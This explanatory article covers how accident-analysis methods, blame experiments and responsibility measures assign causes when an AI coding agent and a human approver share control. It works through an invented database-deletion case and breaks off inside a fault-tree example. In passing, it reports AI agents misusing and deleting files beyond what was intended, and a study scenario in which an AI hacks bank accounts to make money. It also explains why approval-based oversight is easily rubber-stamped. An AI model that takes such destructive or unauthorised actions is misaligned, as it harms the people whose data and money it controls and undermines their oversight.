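# How accident-analysis frameworks assign causes when an AI agent and a human supervisor share control

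## What does an accident model decide before an investigation begins?

Accident analysis is the work of finding out how a harmful event happened, usually to prevent it from happening again. Investigators collect records, physical evidence and witness accounts, put the events in order and then try to explain them. Their explanation always depends partly on a general idea of how accidents happen, which affects which facts they collect and which of those facts they call causes. Safety researchers call this idea an accident model. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a 2009 study of eight investigation manuals, takes its title from the resulting tendency for investigators to report the kinds of causes they set out to look for.

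Accident models differ over how causes combine. *Models of Causation* (Toft, Dell and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes linear models, in which one factor leads to the next, from non-linear models, in which several factors act at the same time and cause harm through their combined influence. An investigator using a linear model looks for the step that somebody could have prevented, while one using a non-linear model is more likely to ask how several conditions, each tolerable alone, occurred together.

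An analysis method is a procedure for investigating an event, usually built on an accident model. The names can make the two hard to tell apart. STAMP is a model that treats accidents as failures to control a system, while CAST is the procedure that applies it to a particular accident. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) keeps this distinction in its list of four widely used methods. Hollnagel and Macleod, in a 2019 article for the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), point out that models provide the rationale for methods but are rarely made explicit in them. A company that trains its staff in a method therefore also trains them in a view of accidents, quite possibly without anyone having chosen that view.

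The choice of accident model matters especially when a machine and a person share control. An AI agent is an AI system that acts by itself through tools, for example by running commands or driving a car. Its supervisor is the person whose job is to watch, approve, correct or stop what it does. The oversight arrangement is everything that determines what the supervisor can see and how much time and power she has to act, including who set those conditions. When the agent and supervisor fail together, investigators reading the same logs may report different causes: a careless supervisor, a faulty AI system, or an oversight arrangement that could not have worked.

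### An invented incident

In a hypothetical incident, a company uses a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, to look after its servers. The agent can run a server command only after a supervisor clicks "approve". She sees 200 requests a day, and each shows only the text of the command, with no explanation of what it will do. One day she approves a command that erases the customer database.

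The company cannot restore the data because the backup was on the same disk. The agent's credential, the digital key that sets its permissions, allowed deletion anywhere. The company had earlier cut the number of reviewers from two to one. Staff had also logged two near misses, events that could have caused this kind of harm but did not, and nobody had acted on them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing the files they could reach, and sorted the causes by role. The AI model contributed to the misuse in 168 reports. The harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and holds most of the safeguards, contributed in 218, and the user's review in 105. These figures add up to 491 because a single report could have causes in more than one role. For much of the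 collection, the question of whether the AI or the human was the cause therefore has no correct answer.

### Cause, blame and where to stop

The usual way to test a suspected cause is to consider whether the harm would have happened without it, which is called the but-for test. The supervisor's click passes because the database would have survived without it. The agent's proposal of the command also passes, as does the credential if a narrower one would have blocked this deletion. Keeping the backup on another disk would have prevented the data loss but not the deletion of the database. Whether the backup's location counts as a cause therefore depends on which of these the investigator defines as the harm.

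Applying the test to the staffing cut yields little better than a guess, because a second reviewer might have spotted the command or might have been just as hurried. The same is true of the near misses, since nobody knows what the company would have changed had it looked into them. The test gives clearer answers about single acts close to the harm than about decisions made months before, regardless of how much each one mattered. It can also miss causes. If two reviewers had both approved the command and either approval was enough to run it, neither would count as a cause, because the command would have run without it. Many investigators prefer the looser term "contributory factor", meaning an act, decision or condition that helped to bring the event about.

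None of this establishes blame. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), moral responsibility typically requires that the person's action led to the outcome (the causal condition) and that the person understood the situation well enough when acting (the epistemic condition). The supervisor's click meets the causal condition. It is unclear whether she understood what the command would do, and the bare text on her screen makes it less likely that she did. In the paper's experiment, people overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash when they had had no meaningful choice. Onlookers can be less forgiving, and the anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

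Every cause has its own causes. The supervisor approved the command because it looked like the others. It looked like the others because somebody designed the prompt that way, and that person was working to a deadline somebody else had set. An investigator has to stop somewhere, and the stopping rule, stated or unstated, determines where. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called this rule pragmatic, because finding the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a practical decision to end the search. Cedergren and Petersen (2011) go further in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, a comparison of national investigation boards, and call the choice arbitrary. They conclude that the causes an investigation emphasises depend heavily on its underlying assumptions about accidents, which come partly from the investigators'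 own understanding and partly from their method.

Rasmussen observed that analyses typically name as the "root cause" an error by someone directly involved in the flow of events, such as a pilot, a process operator or a train driver. Stopping there is convenient because the person is easy to identify and the remedy (retraining, reminding or replacing them) is cheap. Sidney Dekker (2017), another safety researcher, contrasts what he calls the old view, which treats human error as the conclusion of an inquiry, with a new view that starts from the error and asks how it connects to the person's tools, tasks and working environment. Relabelling the error is not enough to move an inquiry to the new view, because it can stop at "loss of situation awareness" just as early as at "carelessness".

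Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was once it is known, makes the early stop feel natural. Dekker's *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* points out that investigators almost always know more about an accident than the people caught up in it did. Someone investigating the lost database goes straight to the fatal line in the log, already knowing what it did, whereas the supervisor saw the same line among 200, with nothing to flag it. *Accident and incident investigation lessons from rocket science*, from the British accident-prevention charity RoSPA, describes workers who had taken a short-cut across a vehicle route hundreds of times without a death; the short-cut becomes "the cause" only when somebody dies.

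Hindsight also affects the wording of reports. In the chapter *They Should Have …*, Dekker argues that phrases such as "she should have checked" or "if only she had refused" describe events that did not occur and leave the real ones unexplained, even though they feel like explanations. The but-for test is also counterfactual, and it can soundly establish that the click made a difference, but it can't explain why a competent person clicked. An investigator who treats its result as an answer to both questions ends the inquiry too early without realizing it.

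### Three kinds of supervision

Whether a click is reasonable depends on the supervisor's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce risk. That covers at least three different jobs. In approval, often called "human in the loop", the agent stops before an action and waits for a person to approve it. In monitoring, or "human on the loop", the agent keeps working while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. In emergency takeover, the machine runs until it fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle, and a person must then take the controls. Real jobs combine these, as when the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had both to monitor and to take over.

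*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why such jobs go badly. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, where operators who had once run the process by hand now watched a computer run it. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

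Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the operator has been given "an impossible task". A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. When the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, nobody can check each decision as it happens. A monitor can at most judge whether the results look acceptable, and even that is doubtful if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

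Taking over control is difficult because skills fade without use. An operator who has spent months watching may be a beginner again when the process goes wrong and expertise is needed. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. At manually controlled plants, they sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act within seconds of an alarm has not had that time. The most reliable automated systems may therefore need the greatest spending on operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

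When nearly every approval prompt is harmless, answering them becomes much like watching a quiet screen, even though the agent stops each time and requires a response. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Stronger evidence comes from the company's experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session with one prompt replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

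These results call for caution because Anthropic published them to support replacing the prompts with its own automated check, and because the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. But other studies point in the same direction. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, so carelessness as a personal trait does not explain the behavior very well. Ignorance of the danger does not explain it well either, since developers who knew of security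 or privacy problems with agents approved without close review more often than those who did not (70% against 43%). This is perhaps because they use agents more, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for use.

The information shown in an approval prompt seems to matter. Zhong and colleagues note that approval prompts display commands but not their effects on files, so a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also authorises whatever code is inside it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of individual permission requests. Plans and commands differ in other ways, and people may reject a plan as a matter of taste, but the rejection rate for plans shows that users can still refuse what the agent proposes.

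Approving every action more carefully is not an easy solution either. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that intervening on each action defeats the autonomy people deploy an agent for, while reviewing only broad patterns is too coarse to catch harm that builds up over many small steps. A company cannot have both full speed and full review, and when it demands both, the supervisor has to compensate for the shortfall.

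### Four questions for any method

An analysis method that is to be of use in a case like the lost database has to help an investigator answer four questions:

1. Could the supervisor see the danger?
2. Did she have time?
3. Did she have the power to stop it?
4. Who set those conditions, and what did they know?

The questions about sight and power have a basis in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), in which Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective only with epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), causal power (the ability to change the outcome), self-control and fitting intentions. Time affects these conditions, and Gaube and colleagues list too little time among the things that stop people from noticing a warning sign. Self-control and intentions get no separate question here because investigators seldom need prompting to ask whether the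 overseer was paying attention and meant well.

The invented supervisor mostly could not see what a command would do, unless she could work out its effect from its text. With 200 requests in an eight-hour day, she had 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, if she did nothing else. She could have saved the data by refusing the command, but she could not use the button to narrow the credential or move the backup.

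An investigator who asks who set the conditions has to look beyond her to the people who issued the credential, put the backup on that disk, and decided that one reviewer was enough. The two logged near misses show that a warning existed inside the company, but not whether it reached those people, and an investigator who stops at the click has no reason to find out.

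## Why does blame settle on the supervisor, and can a fair share be calculated?

Members of the public, jurors and sometimes supervisors themselves also have to decide who was responsible for an accident, usually with less information than an investigator has. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an accident while the technology keeps its reputation. She took the name from the front of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

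Elish's main cases, in a 2019 article, predate today's AI agents by years. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a control-panel light suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. She argued that public accounts of such accidents dwell on the operators' errors and pay less attention to the design that limited what they could know and do.

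The term fits when someone's share of the blame is larger than their share of the control, even if they made errors, as the Air France pilots did. Anyone who applies it to a case therefore needs a way to compare the two shares.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that current AI safety practice similarly shifts responsibility for keeping systems safe to front-line developers and users. The title recalls Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless driving. Some drivers were reckless, but the industry had little reason to change its cars if it blamed drivers for every crash.

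### Experiments on blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do blame the human more in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, using four online experiments about a bank's loan team. Participants read that a person and their partner had made a harmful error, such as discriminating against applicants, and that an internal audit held the team responsible. The partner was an AI system for some participants and a human colleague for others. The story didn't show which team member had caused the error. Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was an even split and higher numbers put more of it on the person.

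| Participants | Whose responsibility they judged | Partner was an AI | Partner was a colleague | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 602 | An employee's, after serious harm | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| (same experiment) | An employee's, after minor harm | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 296 | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 601 | An employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| (same experiment) | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

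The person's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI partner in every comparison, and the seriousness of the harm made no significant difference. Participants who imagined themselves in the team usually assigned a colleague slightly more than half of the responsibility. They assigned less to an AI, although in the first experiment they still kept a little under half for themselves. Participants also disagreed more about the AI team in the serious-harm case, where the spread of answers (the standard deviation) was about twice as wide as for the human team. Some must have put nearly everything on the employee, while others put most of it on the machine.

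Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning how much freedom each team member seemed to have in choosing what to do. Participants saw the AI as a constrained tool and the person as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. Perceived autonomy accounts for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point gap in the second experiment, which is less than half. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The researchers tested two rival explanations, that working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth and that people see less of a mind in the machine, and neither explained the effect. They did not preregister the studies (publish the analysis plan in advance), and every scenario involved imaginary loans.

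Two earlier studies come closer to the supervisor's situation than the case of a loan officer who works alongside an AI. Beckers and colleagues (2022) found that people blamed the drivers of partly automated cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Arnestad and colleagues (2024) found that the mere existence of a manual mode increased the blame people put on a human for an AI's mistake. A "refuse" button is a kind of manual mode, so it may increase the blame put on the supervisor in the invented incident, even if observers learn how little information the prompt gave her.

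Supervisors seem to judge themselves in a similar way. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, the software offered some of the 274 participants six possible actions in each emergency and limited others to four, two or one. Those with only one felt less responsible, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. An approval prompt also offers two options, which on this evidence may be enough to make a supervisor feel responsible, whether or not she can tell which one is right.

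### When people blame the machine more

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, got a seemingly opposite result. They asked people in the UK and the US about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses, and 78 and 45 for blame.

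The ratings reversed when the user had explicitly ordered the hacking. Participants then rated the user above the AI for both causality (82 against 62) and blame (87 against 47). Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the method made no significant difference. Participants apparently cared most about who had chosen the illegal method.

People will hold an AI responsible for choosing a bad method, but they seem to hold a human more responsible for the same choice. Another experiment reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. A human who decided to hack after an AI had asked for money scored about 92 for causality, compared with 80 for an AI in the same position. Even a human following an AI's explicit order to hack scored well above the AI that gave it (83 against 57).

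These results are more consistent with those of Nyilasy and colleagues than they first appear. The loan studies left open who had made the error and compared a person working with an AI to a person working with a colleague. The hacking studies fully described who did what and compared the person with the AI itself. People seem to assume the human was in charge when the facts are missing, but many drop that assumption when the story shows the machine choosing the harmful step.

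Research on driving is similarly mixed. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) contrast two of the best-known results. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made an error, people blamed the automated driver less than the human. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested. Carro and Lagnado list other conflicting results, including a farming scenario in which a robot received less blame than a human or a company for the same decision, and a healthcare study in which the judgements were about equal. The setting probably matters, but these studies differ in so many other ways that it is hard to say how much.

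The lost-database case falls between the versions of the hacking story. The agent chose the command, which should draw blame towards it, but the supervisor authorised that exact command, which makes her a little like the user who ordered the hacking. None of Carro and Lagnado's scenarios includes a person who approves a method the AI has picked. Whether people attribute the choice to the supervisor or the agent probably depends on whether they see her approval as an order or a formality.

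In one of their experiments, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's causality rating was 25, compared with 51 in the earlier experiment that had presented the AI as a single system, although the user had done the same things in both. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so adding a component did not automatically lower the user's rating. The two descriptions went to separately recruited groups, which may account for some of the drop. Adding the AI's developer to the story also lowered the user's rating and left the AI's much the same. Readers may therefore blame the supervisor more after a report that lists only "the agent" and "the supervisor" than after one on the same facts that also lists the credential, the backup and the people who set them up.

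### Dividing fault in court

A court cannot collect damages from an AI system, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors reassign the AI's share of blame when they learn this. They gave each of 199 American mock jurors two of four cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault in the data-loss case because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first".

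The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not bear any fault and asked them to divide it again. Three jurors who had started with identical figures (10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI) show how differently people handled this:

- One moved the AI's entire 15% to the deployer, much as the law makes an employer answer for an employee.
- Another scaled everyone up in proportion, which gave the victim 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%.
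- The remaining juror raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and cut the deployer to 30%, so the company's share fell once its own system was off the list.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. How common it is depends on the baseline. If the deployer should take all of the AI's share, blame leaked in 71 of 97 allocations (73%). If it is acceptable for the other parties' shares to grow in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). Either way, people shift some of the blame they feel towards a machine onto the person who was using it, because that person is still available to take it.

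Jurors in the same experiment also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. These answers predicted the order of the parties' shares of fault fairly well. When a juror's answers placed one party above another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares had been assigned to the parties at random. The answers were much worse at predicting amounts. When a juror gave identical answers about two parties, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% at random. People can apparently rank parties by fault with some consistency, but the percentages they assign are less consistent.

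In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide responsibility by percentage for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving 67% to the driver. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

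The verdict is not final. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending in August 2026. Tesla argues that the driver's negligence caused the crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group that supports the appeal, contends in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that because jurors found the driver primarily responsible, punishing Tesla has no legal basis.

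McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, since he had taken his eyes off the road and most people would expect him to carry much of the blame. The verdict is more interesting for assigning 33% of the fault to the company. The news site Electrek, in a commentary critical of Tesla, stresses that jurors saw internal company evidence and could compare how Tesla had marketed Autopilot with what the system did. Participants in the blame experiments saw no such evidence. Evidence about the designer's choices probably helped to move fault away from the driver, though a single verdict cannot prove it. Nobody could check the 33% figure, because it is the jury's judgement rather than a measurement.

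### Degrees of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to replace that sort of judgement with a calculation. The best-known approach starts from a definition of "actual causality", the causes of one particular event, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. An analyst first builds a model of the event by listing the facts that matter as variables and writing an equation for how each depends on the others. In the invented incident, four variables might each take the value 1 for yes or 0 for no:

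- R: the agent requests the deletion.
- A: the supervisor approves it.
- C: the credential allows it.
- D: the backup is on the same disk.

The permanent loss of the data is then L = min(R, A, C, D), so the loss happens only if all four variables are 1.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* sets out the definition of a cause, which has three conditions, and then extends it. First, the suspected cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, so "she approved the command and sneezed" does not count. The third and main condition is a relaxed version of the but-for test, which is met if the outcome would have depended on the suspected cause had certain other facts been different.

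The relaxed test solves the problem of the two reviewers. Neither approval counted as a cause under the ordinary but-for test, because either one was enough on its own. Under the relaxed test, the analyst supposes that the second reviewer had refused. The first reviewer's approval would then have decided the matter, so it counts as a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the second reviewer's approval.

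Without a further restriction, the relaxed test would count too many things as causes. Chockler and Halpern give the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw might seem to be a cause too, because it would have decided whether the bottle broke if Suzy had not thrown. The definition excludes it by requiring that the link between the throw and the breaking still hold when the analyst restores facts from what actually happened. Once the analyst holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, his throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks, so only Suzy's throw is a cause.

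Chockler and Halpern then turn the number of changes into a score. If an analyst has to alter at least k other facts before the outcome depends on a given cause, that cause has a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1). Anything that is not a cause scores 0. When a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, changing any one supporter's vote changes the result, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. When the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other votes have to change before any one vote matters, so each supporter scores 1/6. The two reviewers score 1/2 each.

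In the case of the lost database, changing any one of R, A, C or D from 1 to 0 saves the data without any other change, so k is 0 for each. The agent's request, the supervisor's approval, the broad credential and the shared disk therefore all score 1. Because the scores are equal, they give no basis for singling anyone out. They also add up to 4, so they are not shares of a whole.

An investigator could find this useful, because it shows that the click shouldn't be singled out as *the* cause. But the score is an odd guide to who should have done better. Suppose ten reviewers see each command and any one of them can let it through. If all ten approve, each scores 1/10. If the rule instead requires all ten to approve, each scores 1, although that rule protects the database far better. A company could therefore lower everyone's score by adopting the less safe procedure.

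As Halpern (2014) acknowledges in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the result also depends on what the analyst puts in the model. If a model of a man's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, smoking can never come out as a cause. Two closely related models of one event can give different answers, and there is not necessarily a right one. Halpern regards this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better.

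Applying that argument to the company's staffing cut requires the same guess as the but-for test did. The cut scores 1 if the analyst assumes that a second reviewer would have refused the command, and less if the analyst assumes that the reviewer would also have approved it in a hurry.

Halpern also describes a refinement that takes account of what is normal, since people tend to pick out unusual events as causes. It might break the tie between the four factors, because approving commands was routine for the supervisor, whereas storing a backup on the disk it is supposed to protect breaks a basic rule of data storage. But the result would depend on who decides what counts as normal. A manager could argue that the shared disk had been normal at that company for years and that approving a destructive command was the exception.

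Responsibility in this sense ignores what people knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate score, the degree of blame. It is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

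Suppose the supervisor, from only the text on her screen, would have estimated a one in 1,000 chance that the command would destroy the database. Her degree of blame is then 0.001, even though her degree of responsibility is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments may depend instead on what a person should have known. If an investigator decides that a competent reviewer would have estimated the chance at one in two from the same text, her degree of blame becomes 0.5. The two logged near misses also matter, because anyone who had read them should have thought a serious loss more likely, and that raises the blame on managers who left the credential and the backup as they were. An investigator still has to make these judgements, but the calculation can separate them and show how much each one affects the result.

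There is some evidence that the measure resembles ordinary thinking. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, a review of research on how people explain events, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants divided responsibility within teams that played a counting game. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's score predicted their answers better than a simple but-for test did. This supports the score as a description of how people judge, but does not show that their judgements are fair. Chockler and Halpern say they left out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, both of which seem necessary for a moral verdict.

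### The human share over many decisions

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that scores of the form 1/(k + 1) are calculated for one past event whose facts the analyst already knows. A designer deciding how to involve a person needs to know how much that person will influence outcomes on average. They also distinguish two kinds of responsibility that people often confuse: role responsibility, which is the duty the organisation assigns to someone, and causal responsibility, which is the difference that person actually makes. A supervisor can have a lot of role responsibility but very little causal responsibility, the situation Elish warned about.

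Their measure uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Writing Z for the action finally taken and Y for everything the automation observed, worked out and recommended, they define the human's responsibility as:

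Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The ratio's denominator is the uncertainty about what will happen, and its numerator is the uncertainty that remains once everything the automation did is known. In the model, only the human can account for that remaining uncertainty, so the ratio runs from 0, when the automation's output completely determines the action, to 1, when the output gives no information about it.

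Take an AI system that recommends "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a supervisor who follows it in 95% of cases, whichever way it goes. The final actions also split evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation faces only the small uncertainty about whether she will override it:

H(Z | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 ≈ 0.29 bits

Her share is therefore about 0.29, even though she changed the outcome in only 5% of the cases. The measure rises steeply at low override rates because rare overrides are hard to predict. A supervisor who overrides 1% of recommendations scores 0.08, and one who overrides 20% scores 0.72.

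Douer and Meyer use the example of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets but leaves the decision to fire to a human operator. Even so, they show that the human share is often low, because an operator who sensibly relies on a good classifier mostly follows its recommendations. They conclude that little can be inferred about a human's influence from a policy of keeping one "in the loop". The measure is probably most valuable before an accident, when a company could use it to check whether a supervisor has any real influence.

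It has serious gaps as a measure of fault. It counts only the part of the human's actions that can't be predicted from the AI's recommendations. If the supervisor and the AI are both perfect judges, they always agree and her share is 0, even though she would have made every decision correctly alone. A supervisor who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends also scores 0, because her actions are just as predictable. The measure also does not reflect whether overrides are correct, so someone who rejects 5% of recommendations at random scores the same 0.29 as someone who rejects exactly the 5% that were wrong. Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits. The model assumes that the pattern of work stays stable, that the human fully understands how capable the automation is, and that time plays no part. A supervisor who pays less attention as the day goes on violates the assumptions about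 stability and time.

Approval prompts cause another problem with the choice of variables. The supervisor's share depends on how the analyst defines the outcome, even when her behavior is the same. A coding agent that asks for permission is always recommending "run it". Suppose the supervisor refuses 3% of requests at random. If the analyst defines the outcome as "run or not run", the agent's recommendation never varies and so gives no information about what she will do. The top and bottom of the fraction are equal, and her share is 1. Suppose instead that the analyst defines the outcome as which command runs, if any, and treats the day's 200 requests as 200 different, equally likely commands. The agent's choice of command now accounts for almost all of the uncertainty. Her refusals contribute only about 0.19 of the total 7.6 bits, so her share falls to about 0.03.

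Even with agreed variables, the measure averages over many decisions, so it cannot divide the fault for one click. It also takes the supervisor's behaviour as given. If she refuses few commands because she has too little time and information to judge them, the company's decisions about workload and screen design affect the result only through her refusal rate. The formula has no variable for the people who made those decisions, so it cannot give them a share.

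## Does root-cause analysis stop at the person who clicked approve?

Root-cause analysis (RCA) is a family of methods that work backwards from an event to causes whose removal should prevent a repeat. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of long-term care, uses a common version with four steps: collect the data, chart the causal factors, identify the root causes and recommend changes. This version assumes that several causes add up before a serious event, and it doesn't require investigators to stop at the supervisor who approved the fatal command. Whether they look beyond her depends mostly on how they chart the causal factors and identify the root causes.

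### Timelines and five whys

A team usually begins with a timeline. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter on investigating incidents, describes a strict version called multilinear events sequencing. The analyst writes a block for each event, recording who acted, what they did and when, without judgemental adjectives or adverbs. Each actor has a separate row, so simultaneous actions line up. The analyst then checks whether the earlier events were necessary for each later one, and whether together they were sufficient. If they were not sufficient, something is missing from the chart.

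For the lost database, this check exposes a gap, because the request and the approval were not sufficient to cause the loss without the broad credential and the shared disk. Those two are conditions that already held when the agent made its request, not events. The technique's developers eventually dropped conditions from their charts, reasoning that a condition stays the same until somebody's action changes it, so the analyst should look for the action. That works if the timeline goes back to the day somebody issued the credential. If it starts on the morning of the loss, the chart will show the command and the click but not the oversight arrangement.

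The simplest way to explain a timeline is the "five whys". As *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program* describes it, the team asks why the problem happened, then asks why again about the answer, and continues until it reaches a cause whose correction should keep the problem from recurring. Suppose that the supervisor tells investigators she did not read the command. Two analysts who agree on every fact could still end in different places:

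| Why? | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The database disappeared from the server. | The agent ran a command that erased the database. |
| 2 | The agent ran a command that erased it. | The supervisor approved the command. |
| 3 | The supervisor approved the command. | She did not read it. |
| 4 | She took it for a routine command. | She had 200 requests to get through alone. |
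| 5 | She did not read it. | The company had cut the reviewers from two to one. |

The first analyst will probably recommend a reminder to read every command, and the second will recommend another reviewer. They differ only because the first divided the early part of the story into smaller steps and so used up the five questions sooner. Stopping at five is arbitrary. The second analyst could also have asked why the company cut the post, and then why it needed to save money.

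Another weakness is that each question gets a single answer, and asking more questions would not fix this. Neither analyst reached the credential, the backup or the two near misses. An analyst who had begun by asking why the company could not restore the data would have gone straight to the backup, and might never have mentioned the supervisor. Teams can reduce this problem with a fishbone diagram, in which they choose several categories of cause and then ask a separate series of whys under each. The diagram helps only if somebody thinks of a category such as "permissions" or "storage".

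### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree lets an analyst follow several branches at once and state exactly how they combine. It can also show alternatives, which an event chart handles badly. When fuel sprayed from a generator's filter and caught fire aboard the cargo ship Nanticoke in 1999, the heat could have come from either of two exposed engine parts. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* notes that an event chart has no symbol for "either", so the paper's chart attributes the ignition to the generator as a whole.

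The analyst puts the harm at the top of the tree and works down through "gates". Everything below an AND gate must occur for the event above it to occur, while any one of the events below an OR gate is enough. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst has decided not to break down further. A simple tree for the lost database looks like this:

- **The company permanently loses the data** (AND)
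  - D: the backup is on the same disk
  - A command erases the database (AND)
    - R: the agent requests the deletion
    - C: the credential allows it
    - The supervisor approves it (OR)
      - N: she does not read the command
      - U: she reads it but cannot tell what it will do

A cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the harm. It is minimal if taking away any one of them makes the rest insufficient. To find the minimal cut sets here, the analyst can treat AND as multiplication and OR as addition:

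Loss = D × R × C × (N + U) = DRCN + DRCU

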